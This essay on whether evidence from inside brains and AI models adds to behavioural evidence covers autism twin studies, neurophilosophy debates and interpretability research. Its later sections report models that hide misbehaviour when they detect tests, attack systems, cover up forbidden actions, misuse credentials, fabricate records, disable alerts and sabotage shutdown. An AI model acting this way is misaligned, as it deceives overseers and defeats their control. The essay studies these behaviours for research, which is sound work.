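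Gopnik also writes that autism is "a wiring problem, not a result of 'refrigerator mothers'". The psychiatrist Leo Kanner, who first described autism in 1943, initially suspected that children were born with it. Cohmer's *Early Infantile Autism and the Refrigerator Mother Theory (1943-1970)* recounts that by 1949 Kanner was describing autistic children as having grown up in emotional refrigerators. The theory's best-known champion was Bruno Bettelheim, who ran a school for disturbed children in Chicago. According to Discover's *The Refrigerator Mother*, he thought autism was a child's reaction to severe emotional neglect, and the view that autism was purely psychological remained widespread until about the 1980s.

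Kanner had noticed that some parents of autistic children seemed detached. Their coldness might have caused the autism, or, as Kanner first thought, the parents and children might have shared an inherited trait. It was hard to tell these explanations apart by watching the families, because the parents who raised the children had also passed on their genes.

The psychologist Bernard Rimland, who had an autistic son, argued for a neural explanation of autism in a 1964 book. Popular Science's *Psychologists once linked autism to schizophrenia* describes how the book encouraged parents to challenge the psychoanalysts. But Ronald and Plomin (2008), in *1977 paper on the first autism twin study*, mainly credit a study of British twins by Susan Folstein and Michael Rutter with changing researchers' minds.

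Folstein and Rutter studied 21 pairs of twins in which at least one twin had autism. Eleven pairs were identical and ten were fraternal. Fraternal twins are no more alike genetically than ordinary siblings. Twins of either kind are normally raised by the same mother at the same time, so if cold mothering caused autism, the other twin should have been autistic about as often in fraternal pairs as in identical ones.

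The researchers assessed the children from case histories without knowing which pairs were identical. By strict criteria, both twins had autism in 4 of the 11 identical pairs and in none of the 10 fraternal pairs. When the researchers counted a broader range of cognitive and social difficulties, both twins were affected in 82% of identical pairs and 10% of fraternal pairs. Ronald and Plomin report that a 1995 follow-up with about twice as many twins, including the original ones, found both twins autistic in 60% of identical pairs and again in no fraternal pairs.

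The study was small, and it assumed that parents don't treat identical twins much more alike than fraternal twins in ways that matter for autism. Even so, it was strong evidence against blaming mothers. It challenged an older explanation, as dissolving arguments do, but the researchers didn't measure anyone's brain. They diagnosed autism from behaviour and compared identical twins with fraternal twins, who are less genetically similar.

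Gopnik's phrase "a wiring problem" therefore goes beyond the evidence from the twins. The genes presumably act through the brain, but the study does not show what they change there. Genes were also only part of the cause, since in seven of the 11 identical pairs only one twin met the strict criteria.

Some of Churchland's examples don't depend on brain evidence either. One that Janssen mentions is Churchland's brother, who was relieved to learn that Klinefelter's syndrome could explain his oddities. Doctors confirm that condition by finding an extra X chromosome. *What is Neurophilosophy and How Did Neurophilosophy Get Started?*, a later overview by Churchland, describes how doctors used to blame an inflamed stomach lining mainly on anxiety and poor diet. In the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that a more fundamental cause was a bacterium. Any science can dissolve a psychological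 explanation like this, so these cases don't show that neuroscience is especially good at it.

### The man with the tumour

In a case that Gopnik takes from Adrian Raine's book *The Anatomy of Violence*, the decisive evidence did come from the brain. A man with no history of paedophilia became obsessed with child pornography and then molested his stepdaughter. After his conviction, doctors found a tumour in his right orbitofrontal cortex, a brain area above the eyes that contributes to judgment and impulse control. The neurologists Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow published the case in 2003. According to the University of Virginia, the man was 40 and the tumour was the size of an egg.

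From a scan alone, the man's tumour and his urges might have been a coincidence. Patrick Kelly, a neurosurgeon at New York University quoted by CBS News, had reason to be cautious because he had never seen a tumour turn anyone into a paedophile.

When surgeons removed the tumour, the urges disappeared. This is better evidence that the tumour caused them, but by then the man had also been arrested and convicted, and fear of prison might have changed his behaviour or what he admitted to his doctors. Months later the tumour began to grow back and the urges returned, which fear of prison can't easily explain. Coincidence is also less likely now, because the urges arrived, disappeared and returned in step with the tumour.

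This evidence still doesn't show whether the tumour created a new sexual interest or weakened the man's control over one he already had, because the urges would have seemed to come and go with the tumour in either case. In most similar cases on record, brain damage had also caused wider problems with impulse control or a general increase in sexual behaviour, which favours weakened control. CBS News notes that, according to the case report, the man did not remember having abnormal urges for most of his life. This favours a new interest, but it is behavioural evidence, and he had an obvious motive to say it.

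Gopnik finds the case impressive but calls it, in one sense, "more neuro-redundancy". He doubts that there is any precise connection between that part of the brain and a desire for children. He suggests that the same pressure in someone else's head might have produced a different forbidden desire, such as an Orthodox Jew's craving for prosciutto. If so, the case mainly confirms that a physical change in the brain can alter what a person wants, which people already knew from the effects of champagne.

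But no one could have learned from the man's behaviour that he had a tumour, or that removing it would stop the urges. The finding was important new information about this patient, even though it was redundant as a lesson about minds in general.

### McGinn's objections

McGinn accepts that the mind depends on the brain, but says this gives philosophers no reason to switch to psychology, let alone neuroscience. If it did, he argues, biologists should become chemists because organisms consist of molecules, and historians should become physicists. This is a version of the argument from levels of explanation.

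Churchland replies in a letter that neuroscience and psychology should develop together, and that finding a structure often helps scientists find a mechanism. When James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA, they could not tell from it how cells make proteins. Other scientists still had to discover the roles of several kinds of RNA and of the ribosomes, where cells assemble proteins. But knowing the structure was a major step towards explaining the process.

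McGinn also argues that Churchland must claim that knowledge of the brain is sufficient for understanding the mind, not just necessary. If mental processes are brain processes, he says, then anyone who understands the brain must also understand the mind. The claim that brain knowledge is necessary is compatible even with dualism, because dualists agree that the mind depends causally on the brain.

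His last point is correct, but the argument about sufficiency is too hasty, because people can know one thing under two descriptions without realising that both describe it. Churchland gives the example of the Morning Star and the Evening Star, which are both the planet Venus. Similarly, a scientist might know a great deal about a pattern of brain activity without recognising it as a memory of a birthday party.

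This reply also creates a problem for Churchland. Temperature is a measure of how energetically molecules move, yet physicists discovered many of the laws of heat before they knew that. So even if mental processes are brain processes, it doesn't follow that psychologists must study the brain to understand them. They may need to for some questions, such as why a person wakes up unable to move, but not for others.

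McGinn's deepest objection concerns consciousness. He thinks scientists may well discover which brain activity gives rise to it, but that this won't explain how electrical activity in cells can produce an experience. He compares us to a blind man who learns how the brain processes colour but still does not understand what colour vision is.

Churchland answers that we shouldn't expect an explanation of something to produce it. She could learn everything about pregnancy without becoming pregnant. McGinn replies that she has misread him. He claimed that the blind man would lack an understanding that only the experience of seeing can give, not that a good theory would make him see. The pregnancy example doesn't answer that claim. But the claim doesn't affect the argument that neuroscience dissolves older explanations, because a doctor can explain why a patient woke up paralysed without explaining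 how brain cells produce the feeling of fear.

### What remains to explain

Another objection is that dissolving an explanation leaves nothing in its place. Gopnik partly accepts this, since he thinks neurology should offer a "sense of relief" from taking too much responsibility for what happens to us, or being too passive about it, rather than "sudden explanatory power". That relief matters, particularly to mothers whom psychiatrists had blamed for their children's autism. But relief isn't evidence that the new account is true, because a false explanation can also bring it.

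Folstein and Rutter removed a false explanation of autism without finding the mechanism that causes it. Three decades later, Ronald and Plomin were still discussing why geneticists had been slow to find the genes, and suggested that many genes might each have a small effect. That doesn't weaken the case against blaming mothers, because evidence can rule out one cause before anyone knows the real one.

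When an explanation already has good support, Churchland expects a challenger to do more than suggest an alternative. She points out that Marshall and Warren found a bacterium and showed experimentally that it explained stomach inflammation better than anxiety did. The account of sleep paralysis comes closer to this standard than the twin studies do, because it identifies what is holding the person still.

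Janssen complains that Churchland often chooses weak opponents. Few philosophers now believe in a soul that outlives the body, and Janssen concludes that the book argues mainly against religious belief and superstition. Explanations that invoke aliens or refrigerator mothers are similarly easy to reject today. A harder test is an explanation that informed people still defend, such as Satel and Lilienfeld's view of addiction.

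Gopnik describes their view that a "brilliant and tormented" alcoholic, and not her heavy drinking, was responsible for her problems. He objects that if doctors could treat the brain circuits involved in heavy drinking, she might be just as brilliant and tormented but no longer a drunk. He adds that a Band-Aid is an excellent cure whenever you can use one.

His objection depends on an imagined treatment. Even if the treatment existed, it would not show that faulty circuits had started her drinking, or that she had no choice about it. Satel and Lilienfeld accept that long-term drug use often changes the brain, so finding such changes in the woman's brain would fit their view as well as Gopnik's and could not rule out either. It would be more useful to know whether people with these changes can stop drinking when they have a strong enough reason, and researchers would have to observe their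 behavior to find out.

Gopnik settles such disputes by asking what someone wants to know. He writes that an explanation can be "at once trivial and profound", depending on the question. Knowing that a switch turns on the living-room light is enough to avoid hitting your shins in the dark. To understand where the light comes from, you also have to know about cables, power stations and waterfalls. Similarly, a drug that acted on the right circuits might be all the help the woman needed to stop drinking, but she would not learn from its success why she was tormented.

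## The same dispute about language models

A researcher might catch a language model lying to a user, check its activations, and report that a "deception feature" was active at the time. Satel and Lilienfeld's complaint about brain scans applies here with little change. The researcher already knew that the model had lied, and since a program's output depends on what happens inside it, there had to be some internal difference between lying and telling the truth.

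The way researchers label features adds to the problem. If they called this one "deception" because it was active in other deceptive passages, they learn little from finding it active in one more. Finding no deception feature in a lying model would not have troubled them either, because they could say they hadn't found the right one yet, just as observers would blame the scanner for a blank scan of Gopnik's teenage boy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the company had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

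Some interpretability researchers make the same complaint. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) repeats a warning by Leavitt and Morcos against explanations that "merely redescribe behavior" and that no result could refute. The deception claim would be more informative if it included a prediction that the feature becomes active while the model's answer still looks honest, or that suppressing the feature makes the model tell the truth, because either prediction could turn out to be false.

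David Bau, who studies neural networks at Northeastern University, told Mounk in *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks* that most questions about how a network works come down to what information it contains and what it uses that information for. A model might represent a sentence as false because it is lying, correcting a pupil's homework or writing dialogue for a villain, so we can learn at most what information the model has from the active feature.

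### Why outputs might not be enough

Anthropic and journalists have compared interpretability to brain imaging. Fortune (2025) described the company's tracing tool as a bit like fMRI. Amodei wants the equivalent of a very accurate MRI, a "brain scan" to check a new model for tendencies to lie or seek power, and for weaknesses that let users get around its safeguards.

Developers set the conditions under which a language model learns, but they don't design the mechanisms it ends up with, so Amodei thinks training could produce a model that deceives people. Anthropic tests for this by talking to models, but Amodei considers the results unreliable because "deceit is precisely the behavior we're trying to find". He compares this kind of test to asking people whether they are terrorists.

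That comparison fits self-reports, but behavioural evidence includes much more than answers to direct questions. Police also watch suspects who think they are alone. Similarly, testers can give a model a chance to deceive someone and see whether it does, provided that the model doesn't recognise the test.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against what the developers intended, the rate unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at detecting tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers identified a direction in its activations that corresponded to this awareness and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour then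 rose to about 8%.

This is better evidence for Amodei's view than the terrorist comparison, because an internal intervention showed that the behavioural score was misleading. But the rate in ordinary use may not be 8%. Subtracting a direction can have side effects, and the DeepMind team says it is hard to verify that a change in behaviour comes from reduced awareness of the test. Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that some models prone to reasoning about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

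Amodei has another argument, which would apply even if every test were realistic. Training may reward a model for appearing well behaved, so its good behaviour afterwards is weak evidence that it has the aims its developers wanted. He would like interpretability to serve as an independent check, like the examples that developers keep out of training to test what a system has learned. He advises against training models directly on interpretability results because the check would then no longer be independent.

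I find no way for researchers to build such a check without behavioural evidence, however.

Researchers have to learn what deception looks like inside a model from cases where they already know the model was deceiving someone. Doctors learned to read MRI scans in much the same way, from patients whose diseases they could confirm by other means. A tool calibrated on obvious lies may miss subtle ones.

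One part of the essay is now out of date. Amodei wrote in 2025 that nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in real-world conditions, because nobody could catch a model thinking such thoughts. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, first author on the addition study, reported that Claude and other systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that investigators now often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its situation prompted the decision. Researchers can tell from behaviour that models do these things, and they look inside to find out why.

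Lee and colleagues argue that two models can give the same answers by different mechanisms, one sound and the other a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs. In one of their examples, models judging whether one sentence follows from another could often get the right answer after seeing only one of the two, so they can't have been comparing them. But researchers can expose that shortcut with a purely behavioural test, by hiding a sentence and checking the answers. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the field found and corrected the problem by experimenting with inputs. They hope interpretability could reveal such shortcuts without anyone having to think of the right test first.

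Evidence from inside a model can also be ambiguous, as their translation example shows. Suppose a model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish using the masculine "el doctor", and researchers find a neuron that makes the output masculine. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron might respond to doctors, which would suggest bias, or to men, which would not. This is underdetermination, where two or more explanations fit all the available evidence. Testing the neuron on sentences about female doctors or male nurses would distinguish between the two explanations. A "deception feature" needs similar tests, because it might respond to fiction or to any false statement.

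### The case against full mechanistic explanation

A month after Amodei's essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott replied in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They compare trying to explain a model through its neurons and circuits to trying to forecast the weather by tracking every molecule in the air. Satel and Lilienfeld made a similar argument about levels of explanation in the brain.

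Hendrycks and Hiscott add that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. The explanation would have to be at least a billion times shorter than the model. If such a short account could capture what the model does, they say, developers could presumably have built a much simpler model. A summary also tends to leave out unusual cases, where risks often arise.

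This is a strong argument against explaining a whole model in a paragraph, but people usually want to know why a model did one particular thing. A paragraph can easily describe the two pathways that Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59, because it doesn't have to cover the model's other abilities.

The point about unusual cases does apply to these smaller explanations. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Researchers spent months finding a group of components involved in one task, but those components performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. In a 2021 study of BERT, an older language model, a neuron seemed to respond to a clear pattern in one set of sentences but responded to quite different sentences in another set.

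Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent". But they don't think studying behaviour is enough, and they recommend representation engineering, in which researchers read and alter patterns of activity across many neurons without working out what each neuron does. They say they have used it to make models more honest and to remove knowledge with dangerous uses. Anthropic's later intervention on Sonnet 4.5 resembled this approach, so its success supports looking inside but doesn't refute Hendrycks and Hiscott.

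OpenAI's published approach to measuring alignment relies much more on behaviour. The company runs fixed tests, watches models during training and real work, and uses AI agents to search for situations in which a model misbehaves. Those agents have found models using other people's credentials to complete tasks, and making up replacement records without telling the user. These discoveries didn't require interpreting the models' neurons. But OpenAI doesn't claim that such methods are sufficient. It acknowledges that its monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take a long time to appear.

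Williams and colleagues reject the charge that mechanistic explanation is reductionist. In biology, a mechanism can involve whole organs, cells or molecules, and scientists choose the level that suits their question. A meteorologist who explains a storm by the rise of warm, moist air describes a mechanism without mentioning molecules. Interpretability researchers can likewise explain a model in terms of groups of neurons or more abstract parts.

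Researchers also disagree about whether a model contains anything that people could understand. Hendrycks and Hiscott call it an assumption that it does, and compare a model to a driver who can't say why they chose one parking space over the next. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that neural networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. The addition pathways show that this is sometimes true, but one success with arithmetic is little evidence of how often.

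Cammarata is more optimistic. Early interpretability researchers studied the image model InceptionV1 closely, but they could easily interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata reports that ordinary improvements to the model's design, with no change in its size or training data, made 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collects reactions to this work. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that the day it was published might be one of the most important in the history of deep learning, while another observer noted that interpretability researchers were much calmer. Mowshowitz considers the work important but doesn't think it means interpretability will soon be solved. If Cammarata is right, the BERT neuron is less typical than Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest. But a list of what every neuron does would be far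 too long for anyone to read and would not explain how the neurons work together to produce a particular answer.

### Judging methods by what they achieve

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind now judges methods by whether they help with a task. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress partly by how accurately they reproduced a model's activations, but the researchers found it hard to say what a better score meant for any practical purpose.

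The researchers learned more from trying the tools on specific problems. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built from a few interpretable features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly wrong. Sparse autoencoders were still useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as internal signs of whether a model knows facts about a particular person or thing.

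In late 2025 the team announced that completely reverse-engineering models was no longer its main goal. Its researchers now choose a problem with a measurable result and start with "the simplest methods", such as changing the prompt and reading the model's written reasoning. They use more complicated tools only when those fail. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had already told Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead. Astral Codex Ten similarly reports that attempts to use maps of features for practical work such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods.

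This approach lets researchers test the dispute over redundancy. If an internal tool does no better than asking the model a well-chosen question, they have no practical reason to use it for that task. But choosing the task is difficult. As Google DeepMind points out, a lie detector might do very well on a benchmark by catching models that explicitly write that they should lie, then fail on a model that deceives strategically.

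Anthropic has also moved away from trying to explain models completely. Its interpretability team once aimed mainly to break models into understandable parts and describe how those parts interact. Lindsey writes that the team now focuses more on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on studying model thinking at other levels of abstraction.

Lindsey is more worried than the DeepMind team about relying on simple behavioural methods. He expects black-box monitoring to become less effective as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The simpler methods that white-box tools have to outperform may therefore get worse, so a researcher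 who follows DeepMind's advice might come to use white-box tools more often.

### The model that said it carried the one

The addition study shows how evidence from inside a model can rule out an explanation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku said that it carried the one, it might have been describing its own calculation, or it might have calculated another way and repeated the method people usually describe. Its answer of 95 and its account of carrying fit both possibilities, but the two pathways that Lindsey and colleagues traced inside the model fit only the second.

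The finding was not redundant for anyone who had believed the model's account of how it added, because it contradicted that account and identified the method the model used instead. A behavioural test that ruled out carrying would still have left many other methods possible.

The study still depended on behaviour. The researchers compared the trace with the model's story, then checked the trace by changing the model's internals and observing the effect on its output. Williams and colleagues call the contrast between mechanistic and behavioural approaches "at best, misleading", partly because researchers often rely on such checks to learn what an internal component does.

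The trace doesn't show that the model lied. To lie about its method, the model would need a representation of how it had added the numbers, and would have to say something else. The study gives no sign that the model had such a representation. People also give mistaken accounts of their own thinking without meaning to deceive.

The study also doesn't show that everything a model says about its reasoning is false. Claude 3.5 Haiku described its method after giving the answer, so the description can't have helped it do the addition. When a model writes out its working first, it can use those steps to reach the answer, and they may be a better guide to what it did, though they may still leave things out. Fortune reports that researchers often find evidence that a model's written reasoning doesn't accurately represent the steps it took.

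A chatbot's false account of how it added two numbers matters little if the answer is right, but a false account would matter much more if a model were helping a bank decide who gets a mortgage. Amodei points out that the law requires lenders to be able to explain such decisions. An applicant who believed the model's false explanation might spend months fixing the wrong problem.

### The model that resisted being shut down

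Researchers can also undermine an explanation of a model's behaviour without looking inside the model. Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even when told to allow the shutdown. Some people took this as a sign that the model wanted to preserve itself.

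*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, by members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to keep running a command to receive problems, then submit all its answers at the end. The third time it ran the command, it received notice that running it again would cause a shutdown, so it could not both obey and finish its work. The researchers counted an episode as compliant only if the model ran the command again immediately, so saving its results or looking through the files first counted as a failure.

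They ran each version of the experiment 1,000 times:

| What the model was told | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message might appear, and it must comply | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, with the shutdown request only after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

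The researchers first read the model's written reasoning. In the version that complied 84% of the time, whenever the model failed to comply, it wrote that it needed to finish its main task or at least avoid losing its progress. This suggested that the model was unsure which instruction to put first. The addition study is a reason not to accept such an account without further evidence, and the researchers tested it by changing the instructions.

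Making the priorities clearer removed the resistance, and the threat of being wiped did not make it worse. Neither result would be expected if a strong drive to survive had caused the resistance. With the same clarified instructions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied fully in 500 episodes each.

The version with the late shutdown request is particularly useful because it removed only the conflict with the maths task. The researchers gave no clear order in advance to shut down, which an obedient model might have followed even if it had a drive to survive. A model that valued its own survival would have had as much reason to resist after submitting its answers as before. Like the twin study of autism, the experiment undermined an explanation without measuring anything inside the model.

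This result doesn't show that these models will always allow a shutdown. Even with no failures in 1,000 independent episodes, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.3%, and could be much higher with different wording. Palisade also tried clearer instructions and still saw some resistance. Palisade's wording also worked less well when the DeepMind team tested it in its own version of the experiment. Google DeepMind says that the models may still have a mild preference for self-preservation, but that they are too sensitive to wording for this experiment to measure it.

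A misunderstanding can also be dangerous, because it can lead an agent to weaken a safeguard without any hidden aim of its own. OpenAI describes an agent that a user had told not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts.

One reader of the DeepMind study objected that ambiguous instructions were not the best explanation for the model's resistance to shutdown. The reader suggested that a model might resist because it infers that a shutdown would prevent it from reaching its goal, and comply only when an explicit instruction outweighs that goal. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal, so developers could not rely on adding a new instruction for every situation. One of the researchers replied that the model had only tried to finish a specific task, and that this was not evidence of a general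 tendency to preserve itself. The reader answered that a model could resist shutdown without such a tendency by repeating this reasoning whenever it had a task.

They largely agree about why Gemini resisted shutdown but disagree about how worrying that reason is. Finding an active "self-preservation feature" would not settle the disagreement, because the feature might represent a wish to survive or just the fact that a shutdown would interrupt the maths problems.

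Gemini may also have behaved differently because it suspected a test, and evidence from inside the model could help determine whether it did. In the episodes where Gemini failed to comply, it considered in its written reasoning whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33% of cases without a warning and 89% with one. Researchers with access to the model's internals could try to suppress that suspicion, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, and see whether Gemini still complied.

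## When evidence from the inside is redundant, stated exactly

Critics who call a brain scan or a model's internal trace redundant may mean that it doesn't improve predictions, that it contains no information they didn't already have, or that the inner details make no difference to what they want to explain. Each of these claims can be stated exactly, and a finding can be redundant in one sense but valuable in another.

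### What a scan adds to a questionnaire

Suppose psychologists want to predict how severe patients' PTSD symptoms will be in a year. In this invented example, a questionnaire explains 0.30 of the variance in later severity, which means its predictions have 30% less squared error than predicting the average for everyone. A brain scan alone explains 0.20, and the questionnaire and scan together explain 0.31. The scan's incremental validity is therefore 0.31 − 0.30, or 0.01.

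Brain scans predict the course of PTSD, but the questionnaire already predicts nearly everything that the scan does. Because of this overlap, the two measures together explain only 0.31. They would have explained 0.50 if they had been unrelated.

The gain from adding a measure depends on what the psychologists already have. A clinic with no questionnaire would gain 0.20 from the scan, and a clinic that started with the scan would gain 0.11 from the questionnaire. Even the 0.01 gain may not be real, because adding almost any measure, including the results of coin tosses, slightly raises the explained variance in the data used to fit the formula. Researchers therefore have to check the gain on new patients.

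A measure that predicts nothing on its own can also be worth adding. For example, a scan might detect whether patients are exaggerating on the questionnaire but be unrelated to how ill they are. Psychologists could still use it to correct the questionnaire scores.

### How much an internal signal could tell an auditor

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) defines redundancy for language models in terms of information. Its result applies to any prediction method, not just to formulas that add up scores.

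Suppose an auditor wants to predict whether a model will approve or refuse mortgage applications. The auditor has a transcript D of earlier applications and the model's decisions on them. The auditor has also asked the model to explain itself, and V is its explanation. W is the output of a white-box tool, such as a set of attribution scores. X is a new application, and Y is the model's decision on it.

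Now compare the best possible accuracy with and without W, when the auditor knows D, V and X in both cases. Zhong and colleagues prove that the gain can't be negative, since the auditor can always ignore W, and that it has an upper limit:

gain in accuracy ≤ √( ½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X) )

The conditional mutual information I(Y; W | D, V, X) measures how much W reduces uncertainty about Y, on average, for someone who already knows D, V and X. The unit is the nat, which is like a bit but uses natural logarithms. The result of a fair coin toss contains about 0.69 nats. If the conditional mutual information is zero, W can't improve the best prediction of Y from D, V and X.

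For a gain of five percentage points, the square root must be at least 0.05, so the tool must supply at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats. That is less than 1% of the information in a coin toss, so a tool that supplies very little information might still be useful.

The proof starts from the auditor's best strategy, which is to predict whichever decision is more likely. W can then raise accuracy by at most the average amount it shifts the probability of a yes. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits that shift based on how much information W provides.

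The formula gives the amount of information a gain requires, but having that much information doesn't guarantee the gain. Suppose D and V already make a yes 90% likely. The tool's reading lowers that probability to 80% a third of the time and raises it to 95% otherwise. It supplies about 0.026 nats, enough for the formula to allow a gain of 11 points. The actual gain is zero, because the auditor should predict a yes after either reading. The readings could still help a bank choose which decisions to check by hand.

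Zhong and colleagues include V to avoid the elicitation confounder, the error of crediting an internal tool with a finding that questioning the model would have produced. If the auditor would have learned from questioning the model that it relies on income, a tool that reveals the same thing gets no credit. Their experiments vary whether the model's explanations are honest, misleading or absent.

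Real auditors can miss patterns that the perfect predictor in the proof would use. For example, the transcript might already imply that the model refuses everyone from certain postcodes, but the auditor might not notice. An attribution score that drew attention to the postcode would then improve the auditor's predictions, even though it would add no information in the formal sense. A real auditor may therefore still need a tool that is found to add zero information, although an ideal auditor could do without it.

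### Details that make no difference

The philosopher James Woodward argues in *Explanatory autonomy* (2018) that an explanation can leave out lower-level details when they are conditionally irrelevant. A lower-level detail is conditionally irrelevant to an effect if intervening to change the detail makes no difference to the effect while we hold the higher-level cause fixed. A correlation is therefore not enough to show that a detail matters.

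One of Woodward's examples is a pigeon that pecks at red targets. The exact shade matters in that changing the target from scarlet to green would stop the pecking. But as long as the target stays red, changing it from scarlet to crimson makes no difference, so an explanation that cites only the colour red loses nothing by leaving out the shade.

Gases are a more realistic case. If we hold the temperature and volume of a gas fixed, almost any rearrangement of its molecules leaves the pressure the same. Woodward says "almost" because a few very unusual arrangements would behave differently. The movements of individual molecules are also irrelevant only to particular effects, such as pressure. They still affect the path of a speck of dust floating in the gas.

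Conditional irrelevance gives the argument from levels of explanation an exact form. Satel and Lilienfeld would be right to leave the brain out of an explanation if brain details made no further difference once the psychological causes were fixed. Woodward doubts that this is generally so. He thinks fundamental physics is unlikely to improve explanations of behaviour, but finds it plausible that facts about the brain still matter to many psychological phenomena after we account for the psychological facts. Sleep paralysis is one example. Two people may wake with the same wish to move, but each can move only if the brainstem has stopped blocking their muscles.

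A detail can predict an effect without explaining it. Smoking stains people's fingers and also causes lung cancer, so a doctor who doesn't know whether a patient smokes can learn something about their cancer risk from the stains. But bleaching the patient's fingers would not reduce that risk. Similarly, a probe might predict a model's answer from internal activity that the model doesn't use to produce it. The probe could have high incremental validity and provide a lot of information, yet changing the activity it reads would not change the answer.

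An internal detail can also explain an effect without improving the prediction. Someone who already knows that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds correctly learns nothing more about the answer to 36 + 59 by tracing the two pathways that produce it, so the tracing has no incremental validity.

The definitions give different results because incremental validity and mutual information describe cases as they normally occur, while conditional irrelevance describes what would happen if someone intervened. Knowing the pathways doesn't help predict the model's answers to ordinary sums, but it helps a lot in predicting what the model will do after a researcher alters it.

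Some researchers want to judge explanations by prediction alone. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, take an explanation of how each input feature affects a model, add up the effects, and measure how well the total reproduces the model's predictions on new data. This check is useful because, when they deliberately damaged explanations, some widely used quality measures scored the damaged version higher than the intact one.

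But reproducing a model's predictions doesn't always show which features the model uses. If income and savings always rose together among mortgage applicants, an explanation that attributed the decisions to savings could reproduce them perfectly even if the model used only income. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that their score measures something narrower than a person's understanding of the model.

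### Different mechanisms with the same behaviour

There is a general argument that evidence from inside a system can't be redundant for someone who wants to know how the system works, because behaviour is always compatible with more than one mechanism.

In the 1970s psychologists disagreed about whether the mind stores mental images in a picture-like form or as propositions, which are abstract descriptions that can be true or false. John Anderson had defended propositions, but in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978) he argued that behavioural evidence alone could not settle the dispute.

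In his main example, people see a tilted letter and decide whether it is normal or a mirror image. In a picture model, the mind stores the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares, turns the grid in small steps until the letter is upright, and compares it with a stored copy. In a propositional model, the mind stores a list of lines and angles, including a number for the letter's tilt, and changes that number in equally small steps. Both models give the same answers and take longer when the letter has further to turn.

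In Anderson's general proof, any theory of this kind has three parts: a way to encode what the person sees, steps that transform the encoded information, and a way to turn the result into a response. Suppose each internal state in the picture theory corresponds to exactly one state in the propositional theory, and the translation can be computed in both directions. The propositional theory can then reproduce any step of the picture theory by translating its own state into the picture, carrying out the step, and translating the result back.

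The proof holds only if the rival theory preserves every distinction that the original makes, so a theory that discards information has no guarantee of success. To match people's reaction times, the rival must also do all its translating quickly enough. Anderson thought psychologists could assume this, because they didn't know enough about the brain to set an upper limit on the speed of translation.

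Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem doesn't support Anderson's conclusions. He objected, among other things, that a propositional model isn't equally credible just because it can be made to fit data that had supported images. That is a reasonable objection to a model that translates everything into pictures and back, since such a model works only because it contains the picture model. The objection is weaker against the model that changes a single number for the tilt, which is simple enough to take seriously on its own.

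Anderson agreed that simplicity and efficiency might help. He thought they could show whether the mind uses one kind of code or two, but probably not whether a code is pictorial. His other exception was "decisive physiological data". In 1978, he didn't think anyone had such data. Researchers later looked for it with brain scanners.

*Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a 1981 paper by the philosopher Ned Block, describes a more extreme case, in which programmers have stored in a machine every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. Whenever a judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and types its next line. It would talk as sensibly as a person for the hour, but Block thinks it would have no intelligence. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism.

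Block claims only that some kinds of processing, such as looking up the next line, don't count as intelligence. He doesn't think a mind must work like ours. He imagines Martians who write for our journals and whose films we enjoy, but whose internal psychology turns out to be quite different from ours. He says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to decide for that reason that they weren't intelligent.

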